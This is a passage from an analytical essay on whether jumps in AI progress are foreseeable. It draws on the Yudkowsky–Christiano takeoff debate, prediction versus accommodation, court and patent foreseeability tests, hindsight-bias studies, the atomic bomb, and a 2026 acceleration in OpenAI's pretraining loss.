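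A critic replied that this was not a track record, because nobody had fixed beforehand what would count as success. That left enormous freedom to choose and interpret the examples. The critic would accept as a track record only a long series of forecasts with probabilities, like those on the forecasting site Metaculus.

A defender of Yudkowsky thought that counting only scored predictions would discard most of the evidence people use to judge a thinker. Linus Pauling's discoveries in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C are both evidence about his judgment, though he stated neither as a probability. The defender guessed that a hundred scored predictions about narrow AI benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence on how well someone reasons about AGI. The defender also accused the critic of a double standard for publicising a list of Yudkowsky's failed predictions,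 which were also unscored. The critic answered that it is fair to point to the misses of someone who claims to anticipate events well but has no scored record.

The defender seems right that unscored foresight is evidence, but the critic also seems right that it can settle little. As Yudkowsky describes them, Hassabis and Amodei showed real foresight by getting both the direction and the mechanism right. They also backed their views with years of work, which may show more conviction than entering a probability on a forecasting website. But Yudkowsky gives no probabilities or dates, and he picks two people whose projects worked. He leaves out researchers who committed their careers to other methods with equal conviction and failed. Hassabis and Amodei were also partly forecasting their own work, so they could help make their forecasts come true.

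Such examples can't show whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was better at judging how often trends break. Christiano proposed a direct test, in which the two would choose some measurable trends and each state the probability of a break. He also pointed out that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky could not later cite those years as support for his view over Christiano's.

### Predicting a result and fitting it afterwards

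Yudkowsky complains about smooth curves that people find only after a jump. Finding such a curve is an example of what philosophers of science call accommodation, which means building a hypothesis to fit data one already has. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether data support a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted them. William Whewell thought a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress mainly the ignorant.

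Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting, which means matching the random errors in the data as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same measurements. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before building a theory to fit it. Annie's theory may match the data more closely than Penny's but do worse on the next measurement, because she may have overfitted.

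One remedy is to charge a theory for its flexibility. The Akaike score, which Hitchcock and Sober use, estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data:

A = log Pr(data | best-fitting curve) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and a higher score is better. Suppose a straight line, with two parameters, has a log-probability of −20, and a wavy curve with six has −18. The wavy curve fits better, but its score is −24 against the line's −22, so the line is the better bet for next year.

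If we can examine both theories and calculate their scores, it doesn't matter who saw which data first. Penny's success counts in her favour when we don't know what the theories are or how she and her rival arrived at them. That helps to explain the dispute over track records. Others can check the parameters of a published model of AI progress, but an analyst who relies on a feel for the field can show them only past predictions and how those turned out.

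Accommodation can produce well-supported claims. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score from a list of the students' scores. The answer comes entirely from the data, and it is as well supported as any claim could be. Similarly, an engineer who studies the shirt-folding robot in 2035 may explain its success correctly, but the explanation would not be evidence that anyone could have foreseen that success in 2030.

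*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) argues that we have more reason to suspect that someone doctored the data to suit a hypothesis when the hypothesis came before the data than when it was built to fit them. Someone other than the forecaster should therefore probably decide whether an AI forecast came true. A laboratory that announces a target score and then runs the test itself has a motive to keep adjusting the test until the model reaches the target.

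### What a competent observer should have known

If nobody wrote a forecast of an advance, there is nothing to score, so someone has to judge whether a competent person would have foreseen it from the evidence at the time. Courts have long experience of making this kind of judgment.

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal considered the case of two men paralysed from the waist down by spinal anaesthetics in an English hospital in 1947. To prevent infection, the staff kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and some of the disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist knew that cracks were dangerous and had inspected each ampoule, but did not know that cracks could be invisible. A textbook first drew British doctors' attention to invisible cracks in 1951. One judge warned, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles."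 The court asked what competent anaesthetists knew in 1947 and found no negligence.

Some hospitals were already dyeing the disinfectant a deep colour, which would have revealed the leak, but the anaesthetist had never heard of the practice. The court did not fault him for this, because it judged him by what an ordinary competent specialist would have known, which was less than the profession as a whole knew. An AI researcher who missed an obscure paper could make the same defence.

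Even under a fixed standard, whether an event counts as foreseeable depends on the evidence the court hears. In the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), furnace oil had spilled from a ship into a harbour and caught fire, damaging a wharf. After hearing from a distinguished scientist, among others, the trial judge found that the ship's charterer could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water, so the wharf's owner lost. The owner of two ships at the wharf sued separately over the same fire, as Quimbee's *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v. Miller Steamship Co* recounts. In 1966 the Privy Council ruled for the ships' owner, because the evidence in this second case showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small but real risk.

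Patent law applies a similar test to inventions. In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious at the time to a person of ordinary skill in the field. The leading case, the Supreme Court's *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), concerned an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor on a fixed pivot. Adjustable pedals and electronic sensors already existed, and an earlier patent advised putting the sensor on a part that didn't move. A lower court had upheld the patent because it saw no specific reason in the earlier work for a designer to combine these pieces. The Supreme Court found this reasoning too rigid, since an ordinary designer has some creativity and can fit known pieces together.

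The Supreme Court also warned against hindsight. Most inventions combine things that people already knew, so finding every piece in earlier work doesn't prove that the combination was obvious. But when there is a known need and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, a skilled person has good reason to try them. If one works as expected, showing that it was "obvious to try" may be enough to show that it was obvious.

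The Federal Circuit's *In Re Patrick H. O'farrell, Barry A. Polisky and David H. Gelfand* (1988) had already described two situations in which something can be "obvious to try" and still not be obvious. In one, researchers face many possible choices with no sign of which will work. In the other, they have a promising general approach but only general guidance on how to make it succeed. According to Filewrapper's *Kubin decided* (2009), the court kept both exceptions after the pedal case. People who knew only that some line of AI research looked promising would fall under the second, because they didn't know enough about the mechanism to expect success.

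The inventors in the 1988 case fell under neither exception. They had found a way to make bacteria produce a chosen protein by attaching a foreign gene to one of the bacterium's own. Two of them had already published most of the method, along with early evidence that it would work, and had suggested the remaining step. The inventors argued that nobody could be sure of the outcome until someone tried it. The Federal Circuit answered that obviousness requires only a reasonable expectation of success, not certainty.

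Patent law's reasonable expectation of success is a much higher bar than the small but real risk in the second harbour case. Negligence law is about whether someone should have taken precautions, which even an unlikely fire may justify, while patent law is about whether the public would soon have had the invention anyway. A claim that something was foreseeable therefore needs a probability, as a forecast does. If a competent specialist in 2030 should have given the shirt-folding robot a 10% chance of arriving by 2034, that might be reason enough for a laundry to avoid a ten-year lease on its old machines, but it would be a poor reason to call the robot obvious.

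## How hindsight distorts both answers

Anyone judging what a competent specialist in 2030 should have expected of the shirt-folding robot will probably know that it arrived in 2034. Knowing this tends to make its arrival seem more foreseeable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. It can also affect whether the advance seems to have broken the trend, because an analyst who knows the result can choose a metric or a curve to suit it.

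### Experiments with known outcomes

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started this research. Students in Israel read a short description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were false.

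| Outcome of the war | Average probability from students who read no ending | Average probability from students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, the students who had read an ending thought it more likely than the students who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

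Some of this increase could be reasonable, since an outcome can teach people something about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore gave 80 more students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been given one. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who hadn't. A historian who asks what other people should have expected faces much the same task.

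People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, when the same people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. The effect pooled across all its comparisons was only 0.12 standard deviations. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas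 of replications, lists a third attempt, which also failed.

Across many studies, the average effect of hindsight is moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Both analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the averages may exaggerate the bias in judgments of real events.

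Even a moderate bias can change a decision if the probability is close to a threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could hire an operator through the winter, for $100,000 a year, to raise the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

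One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood, and only 24% chose to hire the operator. A second group heard nearly identical evidence at a mock trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. In this group, 57.7% held the city responsible, although the judge had told them to consider only what the city knew when it decided.

We can't tell from this experiment which group judged the risk correctly. Kamin and Rachlinski note that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, in which case the planners were too relaxed. A trial also encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. But the students at the trial also tended to rate a flood as more probable, so blame alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

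### Why outcomes come to look obvious

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, divides the bias into three beliefs. People may think that they predicted the outcome, that it had to happen, or that they could have known it would.

Several processes contribute to these beliefs. When people learn an outcome, the facts that fit it come to mind more easily than the facts that don't. People also look for a causal story, and the better the story, the stronger the bias. A surprising outcome can also strengthen the bias if people manage to explain it. They then mistake the ease of explaining the outcome for a sign that it was likely. Fischhoff compares this reasoning to solving a maze backwards, which hides the wrong turns one could have taken from the entrance.

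Motives can distort hindsight in either direction. Roese and Vohs report that after a failure, people who felt in control tend to claim they could never have foreseen it, while bystanders tend to claim they knew it would happen. After an accident with an AI system, we might therefore expect its developer to understate how foreseeable the accident was and commentators to overstate it.

### How well "consider the opposite" works

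The usual advice for reducing hindsight bias is to think of reasons why things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians learned a patient's diagnosis and then judged how likely it had looked from the symptoms. Those who first gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, but still some.

Listing more ways the outcome could have been different does not always reduce hindsight bias. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) used the Gurkha war again, with 79 students. Those who didn't know who had won gave either side a 48% chance on average, while those who knew gave the winner 58%. Other students, who also knew, first listed ways the losing side could have won. Those asked for two gave the winner 54%, which was not significantly different from either 48% or 58%. Those asked for ten gave the winner 68%.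 They had found the task hard, and seem to have concluded from this that the losing side never had much of a chance.

Roese and Vohs consider imagining alternative outcomes consistently effective against hindsight bias, and recommend stopping at two or three. The evidence seems weaker than that. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, the judge warned a third group of students about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but 56% still held the city responsible. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that people have to write the alternatives down. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that simple warnings have no discernible effect and suggests that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives might do more.

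For a historian of AI, that would mean writing down one or two rival approaches that could have won, and why serious researchers backed them.

### Finding precedents by working backwards

In the first Gurkha experiment, students also rated how relevant each fact was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale, and their ratings varied with the ending they had read. For example, students who thought the British had won gave an average rating of 5.8 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1, and those who had read no ending rated it 4.3.

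Hindsight can also mislead a historian who reads old research papers. Suppose that in 2030 there were eight rival methods of teaching robots to fold shirts, each with five enthusiastic papers behind it, and that only training on videos later succeeded. A historian in 2035 searches for early work on videos, finds the five papers and concludes that the field had clear warning. But a reader in 2030 who took five enthusiastic papers as a sign of success would have seen that sign eight times and been right once. The papers justified giving the video method about a 12.5% chance of success, unless something in them made it look better than the other seven. The historian would have to read all forty papers to check whether it did.

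Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. She wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but beforehand it is obscure and has conflicting meanings.

Historical analogies offer the same freedom, because one of them will look right afterwards whether AI develops gradually or suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side keeps responding with a new comparison. For example, comparing AI to the computer suggests that it should develop over decades, while comparing it to the nuclear bomb suggests that it should arrive all at once.

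Outcomes shouldn't be ignored completely, though. *Finding Error*, a law article, argues that an outcome can be good evidence of what a well-placed person believed, especially if that person now has reason not to be fully open about it. Suppose a laboratory releases a model that does far better than its predecessors, and outsiders don't know the results of the laboratory's earlier private tests. Before the release, they thought strong and weak results were equally likely. Strong results would have justified an 80% forecast of the jump and weak results a 20% forecast, so they expected the engineers' forecast to be 50% on average. Once the jump happens, the probability that the results were strong rises to 80%, and the expected forecast rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

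The outsiders are right to revise their view of the engineers in this way, but not their view of what a newspaper reader could have known, because the reader never saw the tests.

### Choosing the metric afterwards

Hindsight affects the measurement of a discontinuity when the analyst chooses which list of records to use, where to start it and what curve to extend. The choice of curve mattered greatly for the *Great Eastern*. After that, the analyst only has to do arithmetic, which a faulty memory can't change.

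Suppose an analyst can choose from five metrics, two curves and three starting dates, which gives 30 possible analyses, and a new system breaks the trend in ten of them. The analyst could publish one of those ten to call the system a leap, or one of the other twenty to call it routine, and the result would be correct either way. But the fairest short description is that the system broke the trend in a third of the analyses.

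An analyst who may also invent a new scale can remove any break. Suppose a metric stands at 10, 12, 14 and 16 in four successive years and then reaches 60 in the fifth. On a linear trend, the last result is 21 years ahead. Now define a new score, s, that gives each value the number of its year:

s(10) = 1, s(12) = 2, s(14) = 3, s(16) = 4, s(60) = 5

The new score rises by exactly one point a year, with no break. The same rescaling works for any series that keeps rising. But we can't use the new scale to predict year 6, because we haven't yet decided whether 61, 6,000 or some other value will count as 6. The rule for a logarithmic scale is fixed before the data arrive, so extending a straight line on it gives a definite prediction.

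The historical data may also change. Christiano defined a fast takeoff as one in which world output doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years. He once said he had chosen this criterion to be more abrupt than any plausible precedent. Another participant replied that, in one set of estimates, AI Impacts had found two similarly abrupt accelerations around the time people took up farming. Christiano accepted that his claim was wrong, but doubted the numbers and suspected that later revisions would soften both accelerations. He could well be right, since the early figures seem to be mostly population estimates combined with an assumption that output per person stayed about constant. Still, whether people expect smooth progress or jumps, they have more reason to question data that conflict with their expectations.

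### The argument over smooth abstractions

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated what a smooth curve shows if someone finds it only after the event.

1. Gradualists such as Hanson seem to have been surprised by the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, judging by what they had written beforehand.
2. Afterwards, a gradualist can describe the same events in terms that make them look smooth and unsurprising.
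3. Such a description, which Yudkowsky calls a smooth abstraction, is always available in hindsight, and there will be one "when the world ends too".
4. So the existence of a smooth abstraction doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the event in practice.

Christiano answered with an argument about what this view implies for the future.

1. If some measure was smooth all along, and the only difficulty was knowing which, then people could have listed the plausible candidates in advance.
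2. On Yudkowsky's view, some of those candidates should break sharply.
3. For any candidate that someone names, a gradualist should therefore give a higher probability that it stays smooth than Yudkowsky does.
4. So the two can bet on named measures now, without waiting for the end of the world.

Yudkowsky's third premise is true in the sense illustrated by the invented score above, and his conclusion follows from it. If an analyst could have found a smooth curve whatever happened, finding one is no evidence either way about whether the event was predictable. But some smooth curves, such as a steady exponential that people were already plotting, were available beforehand. The argument only rules out using curves that someone chose after seeing the result as evidence.

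Christiano's reply makes gradualism testable. As an invented example, suppose he and Yudkowsky name 20 independent metrics, and Christiano gives each a 5% chance of breaking its trend within a year while Yudkowsky gives each 15%. Exactly one break would be about 2.8 times as likely under Christiano's estimate as under Yudkowsky's, while exactly three would be about four times as likely under Yudkowsky's. A few years of such results could show which of them better understands how often these metrics break.

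The weak point is Christiano's third premise, because Yudkowsky's probabilities for the next few years may not differ from his. Yudkowsky described his view as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and said both of them would extend straight lines while there were lines to extend. If so, the bets would end in a draw. Christiano thought they did disagree about the near term. Besides trend breaks, he offered to bet on how much spending on AI would grow and whether AI profits would come mostly from areas that were already nearly as profitable. He guessed, for example, that the value of machine translation would grow by closer to a factor of two a year than a factor of ten.

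Even a clear win for Christiano would show only that progress is usually smooth on measures people can name in advance, and the measure that matters most for the danger from AI might not be among them. Yudkowsky said he cared less than Christiano about quantities such as investment in a chip company, and more about AI suddenly gaining new kinds of abilities. Nobody could have bet on the effective IQ in Alexander's example, because people at the time had no way to measure it.

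Christiano has a rule for choosing metrics beforehand. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that evolution gradually changes the traits it selects for, but that other traits can change very fast. Chimpanzees were not under strong selection for science or technology, so the sudden rise of humans in those areas doesn't show that AI will jump in usefulness, which developers work hard to improve. This rule limits how freely people can choose metrics afterwards, if they can agree in advance on what developers are trying to improve. Yudkowsky replies that selection for simple tasks, such as chipping handaxes, happened to produce minds general enough to build nuclear plants.

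Another critic found a similar freedom in Christiano's claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. After a small start-up overtakes a large company, a gradualist can say that the start-up's niche was uncrowded. The Wright brothers worked in an uncrowded field if we count only heavier-than-air flight, but a fairly crowded one if we include balloons and airships. One reply, which the critic thought made sense, was that narrower fields should generally be jumpier because jumps average out in broad ones. This reply helps only if someone draws the boundary before the jump, or applies the same boundaries to fields where no jump occurred.

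### Fixing the question in advance

The simplest protection against hindsight for future events is to register forecasts and metrics before the results come in. An analyst registering a test for a discontinuity has to state the data source, the starting date, the curve and the size of jump that will count as a break. Registering several metrics and reporting all of them is safer, because a benchmark may fall out of use or models may reach its maximum score.

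Registration can't help with advances that have already happened. For those, a historian can ask people who don't know the outcome to read the earlier literature and give probabilities, as Fischhoff's first group did for the Gurkha war. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal for courts, in which jurors would decide, before learning what happened, whether a defendant was careless. They doubt it would work well, because jurors would almost certainly realise that there had been an accident.

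If a historian gives old AI papers to readers who don't know the outcome, but includes only papers about training robots on videos, the readers can guess that this method won. The historian therefore needs to include papers on rival methods, in proportion to how much attention each method received at the time.

For obscure advances, a historian could also borrow Fischhoff's false endings. One group would hear that the video method had won, and another that a rival method had. If each group found its own winner easy to foresee, their confidence would have come from the ending and not from the papers. (The historian should correct the false ending afterwards.)

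### Language models that know only the past

Almost every knowledgeable reader has heard of a famous result, so few can judge without hindsight whether it was predictable. A language model trained only on text from before the event might avoid this problem, as long as no later knowledge had leaked into its training data. A researcher could ask the model for the probability of the advance and of several similar advances that never happened, then check whether it gave the real one a clearly higher probability.

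Later information could reach the model in several ways. A web page first published in 2029 may contain a paragraph its author added in 2035. People who train the model to answer questions may write examples that reflect what they know now. If the model can search the web, a date filter may let through misdated pages, and the search engine may rank old papers by how famous they became. The researcher's question can also give away the answer. If the researcher asks whether a robot trained on videos will fold twenty shirts in five minutes, the model can infer which method and which number to take seriously.

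A researcher can check for some of these leaks by asking about later facts that nobody could have inferred, such as winning lottery numbers. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing would give about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 40 would be strong evidence of a leak. A score of 25 would be weaker evidence that there is no leak, since a well-known AI advance is likely to appear in many more stray documents than a lottery result.

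If a model free of leaks gave the advance a high probability and the false alternatives low ones, the available text probably contained enough to infer it. People at the time might still have been unable to foresee the advance if the model could combine information from far more papers than any specialist could read. If the model failed, the advance might have been unforeseeable, or the model might have been a poor forecaster. The model would also lack what researchers knew but hadn't written down, such as the results of unpublished experiments.

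## Breaks in the trend that were foreseen, or could have been

In early 1945, the scientists building the atomic bomb had a fair idea of what it would do, but almost nobody else did. The bomb was thousands of years ahead of a long trend, so it is a good test of whether a huge discontinuity must also be a surprise.

### The size of the nuclear break

AI Impacts measures the break in the energy an explosive releases for its weight, compared with TNT. Its record runs from 0.5 in about the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942. On an exponential trend, that is one doubling every 605 years. The early nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, so by the usual formula the discontinuity is

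605 × log₂(4,500 / 1.85) − 3 ≈ 6,800 years

which AI Impacts rounds to 7,000. On a straight line it would be 3.8 million years. The choice between the two curves changes the number enormously but not the verdict.

The choice of metric does change the verdict. AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though it calls the evidence weak. A rough sum shows why. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bombs, cost about $2 billion, and the three it exploded in 1945 released as much energy as some 57,000 tons of TNT. That is about $35,000 per ton, many times the price of TNT. (Later bombs cost much less, because the factories already existed.)

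### Who saw the bomb coming

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. He took the physics from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had stressed how much energy radioactive elements contain. In the novel, aeroplanes drop the bombs on cities during a war in the 1950s, and the bombs keep erupting for weeks instead of going off in a single blast.

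In the novel, a scientist learns to set off radioactivity artificially in 1933. Two French physicists produced artificial radioactivity in early 1934. Wells had no method for predicting the date, so he deserves no credit for it. He deserves some credit for the general idea, although he was not a reliable judge of weapons. In 1901 he had written that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking.

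The best-known doubter was Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". His reason was sound. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, but nuclei repel protons, so nearly all the protons missed and the process used far more energy than it released.

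Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had read Wells's novel, saw a newspaper report of the speech and looked for a way round the argument. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would double at every step. About 80 doublings would split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

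Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work, and over the next four years he failed to find one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth maintaining. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing the paper that revealed the splitting, or fission, of uranium.

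So the man who had the right mechanism had almost given up on it just before the decisive discovery. That discovery could also have come sooner, since fission was arguably foreseeable from 1934, at least as a possibility worth testing. That year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in print that the nuclei might instead have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up.

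Even after the discovery, good physicists disagreed about what it meant. When Szilard raised the prospect of a chain reaction in uranium in early 1939, Fermi called it a remote possibility. Their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Given Fermi's estimate, the chain reaction his team achieved in 1942 carried 3.3 bits of surprise.

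In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote the memorandum that came closest to forecasting the atomic bomb itself. Most physicists had been thinking about natural uranium, which seemed to require tons of material. Frisch and Peierls instead considered pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. They calculated that about 600 grams would sustain an explosive chain reaction and that a 5-kilogram bomb would equal several thousand tons of dynamite. They also described setting it off by bringing separate pieces together quickly.

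Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass by a factor of about 80, because they overestimated how readily neutrons split uranium-235. Their conclusion still held, since a bomb with 50 kilograms of uranium fits in an aeroplane. The British MAUD committee developed the idea and in July 1941 estimated when a bomb could be ready.

| | Mechanism | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1914 | Artificial radioactivity that burns for weeks | Bombs that destroy cities | 1950s |
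| Szilard, 1934 | Neutron chain reaction in an unknown element | An explosion, with no figure | None |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Fast chain reaction in uranium-235 | Several thousand tons of dynamite | None |
| MAUD committee, 1941 | The same, with 11 kilograms | 1,800 tons of TNT | End of 1943 |
| The Hiroshima bomb | The same, with 64 kilograms of enriched uranium | About 15,000 tons of TNT | August 1945 |

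By 1941, a small group had forecast the mechanism correctly, the size to within a factor of ten, and the date to within two years. The earlier forecasts were all much less accurate.

The scientists at Los Alamos who built the atomic bomb were still unsure how powerful it would be just before the first test, in July 1945, and they ran a betting pool on it. Norman Ramsey chose zero, Robert Oppenheimer 300 tons of TNT and Edward Teller 45,000. The result was over 20,000. Ramsey's bet allowed for no break in the trend, but even Oppenheimer's cautious one implied a very large break. A bomb of that design weighed nearly five tons, so a yield of 300 tons would have made it about 64 times as powerful as TNT for its weight, roughly 3,000 years ahead of the trend.

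### How secrecy divided the observers

How well people outside the project could foresee the bomb depended on what they had read and when. Newspapers reported on fission in 1939, and in May 1940 *The New York Times* put uranium-235 on its front page. Then American physicists agreed to stop publishing on the subject. It was public knowledge that a bomb might be possible and roughly how it would work, but the public had no access to the calculations that made one look practical.

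Despite the secrecy, outsiders could infer a surprising amount about the atomic bomb from public evidence. Cleve Cartmill used published sources to write a story about a uranium-235 bomb, which *Astounding Science Fiction* printed in March 1944. It contained enough physics to prompt a visit from a counter-intelligence officer. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

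Other well-placed people were surprised. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, told him the bomb "will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives". Knowing the history of explosives probably misled him, because nothing in that history pointed to a weapon thousands of times more powerful. Werner Heisenberg, one of the German nuclear physicists being held by the British, at first refused to believe that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was atomic. He knew the physics of chain reactions well, but not how far the Americans had got with them.

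Whether people foresaw nuclear weapons therefore depended on what they knew, but the 7,000-year break in the trend was the same for all of them. Insiders foresaw the weapons in detail, readers of physics news could have foreseen the possibility, and most people had no warning.

The date was hard to predict partly because it depended on a decision. Niels Bohr argued in 1939 that separating enough uranium-235 would mean turning a whole country into a factory. By 1944 the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, so Bohr was roughly right about the effort required, but he was wrong to think that no one would make it.

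### Structures announced before they were built

Large structures show a break and a forecast side by side, because builders publish their plans. At 300 metres, the Eiffel Tower far exceeded the previous record of 169 metres, set by the Washington Monument five years earlier. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 10,000 years in the record of the tallest structures ever built. The long-run trend, which it starts in 10,000 BC, had been rising by only about 1.4 centimetres a year. (AI Impacts doesn't count this discontinuity as robust, since there was so little ongoing progress to depart from.)

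Anyone in Paris could have known about the Eiffel Tower two years before it was finished. Gustave Eiffel signed the contract in January 1887, and within weeks a group of well-known artists published a protest against the tower, objecting to both the height and the completion date they foresaw.

Announced plans are not always carried out, though. Richard Trevithick proposed a 1,000-foot iron column in the 1830s, and an American firm proposed a tower of the same height for an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876. Nobody built either. After Eiffel's success, promoters in London began a taller tower at Wembley, but it stopped at its first stage and was later demolished. Someone who believed every such plan would have predicted the Eiffel Tower, but also three structures that were never completed. Eiffel's signed contract and reputation for iron bridges were better evidence that his tower would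 be built than the plan itself.

AI Impacts evidently meant to study how often people anticipate breaks of this kind. Its spreadsheet has a column for evidence that people anticipated each discontinuity, one for any clear reason they might have done so, and one for how many years ahead major governments did. The researchers appear to have left all three blank, even for nuclear weapons.

They did use another column, which records whether a discontinuity was anticipated "by us or submittor", apparently meaning the researchers or the person who suggested the case. Nuclear weapons, the printing press and the 1987 superconductor appear to be marked 1, for yes. The Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon of 1918, is marked 0, and the first transatlantic telegraph has a question mark. These marks probably record whether someone in the 2010s, with hindsight, expected to find a jump in the data. So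 we can't yet use the largest collection of technological discontinuities to tell what share of them anyone foresaw.

### The kink in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which it had kept private for years, as a first step towards shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This loss is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

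According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model about 0.76. Undoing the logarithm turns a loss of 0.99 into a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 into 47%.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for a change in the trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, took the 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date:

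L(t) = c − 0.022 × (t − b) before the break

L(t) = c − 0.156 × (t − b) after it

Here t is the date in years, b is the date of the break, February 2026, and c is the loss then. The later line is 7.1 times as steep as the earlier one. Cotra and colleagues call the acceleration "very striking". Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

The fit with a break has four adjustable numbers (two slopes, the break date and the loss at the break), while a single line has two. On the Akaike score, the two extra numbers are justified only if they raise the log-probability of the data by more than 2. They very likely do, but the exact ratio between the slopes is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times,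 depending on how the trend is fitted. METR also left out an unreleased OpenAI model.

OpenAI's resulting lead over the trend depends on the method even more than the ratio does. On the steeper line, the loss falls by 0.117 in the nine months after the break. That fall would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so the models are about 4.6 years ahead.

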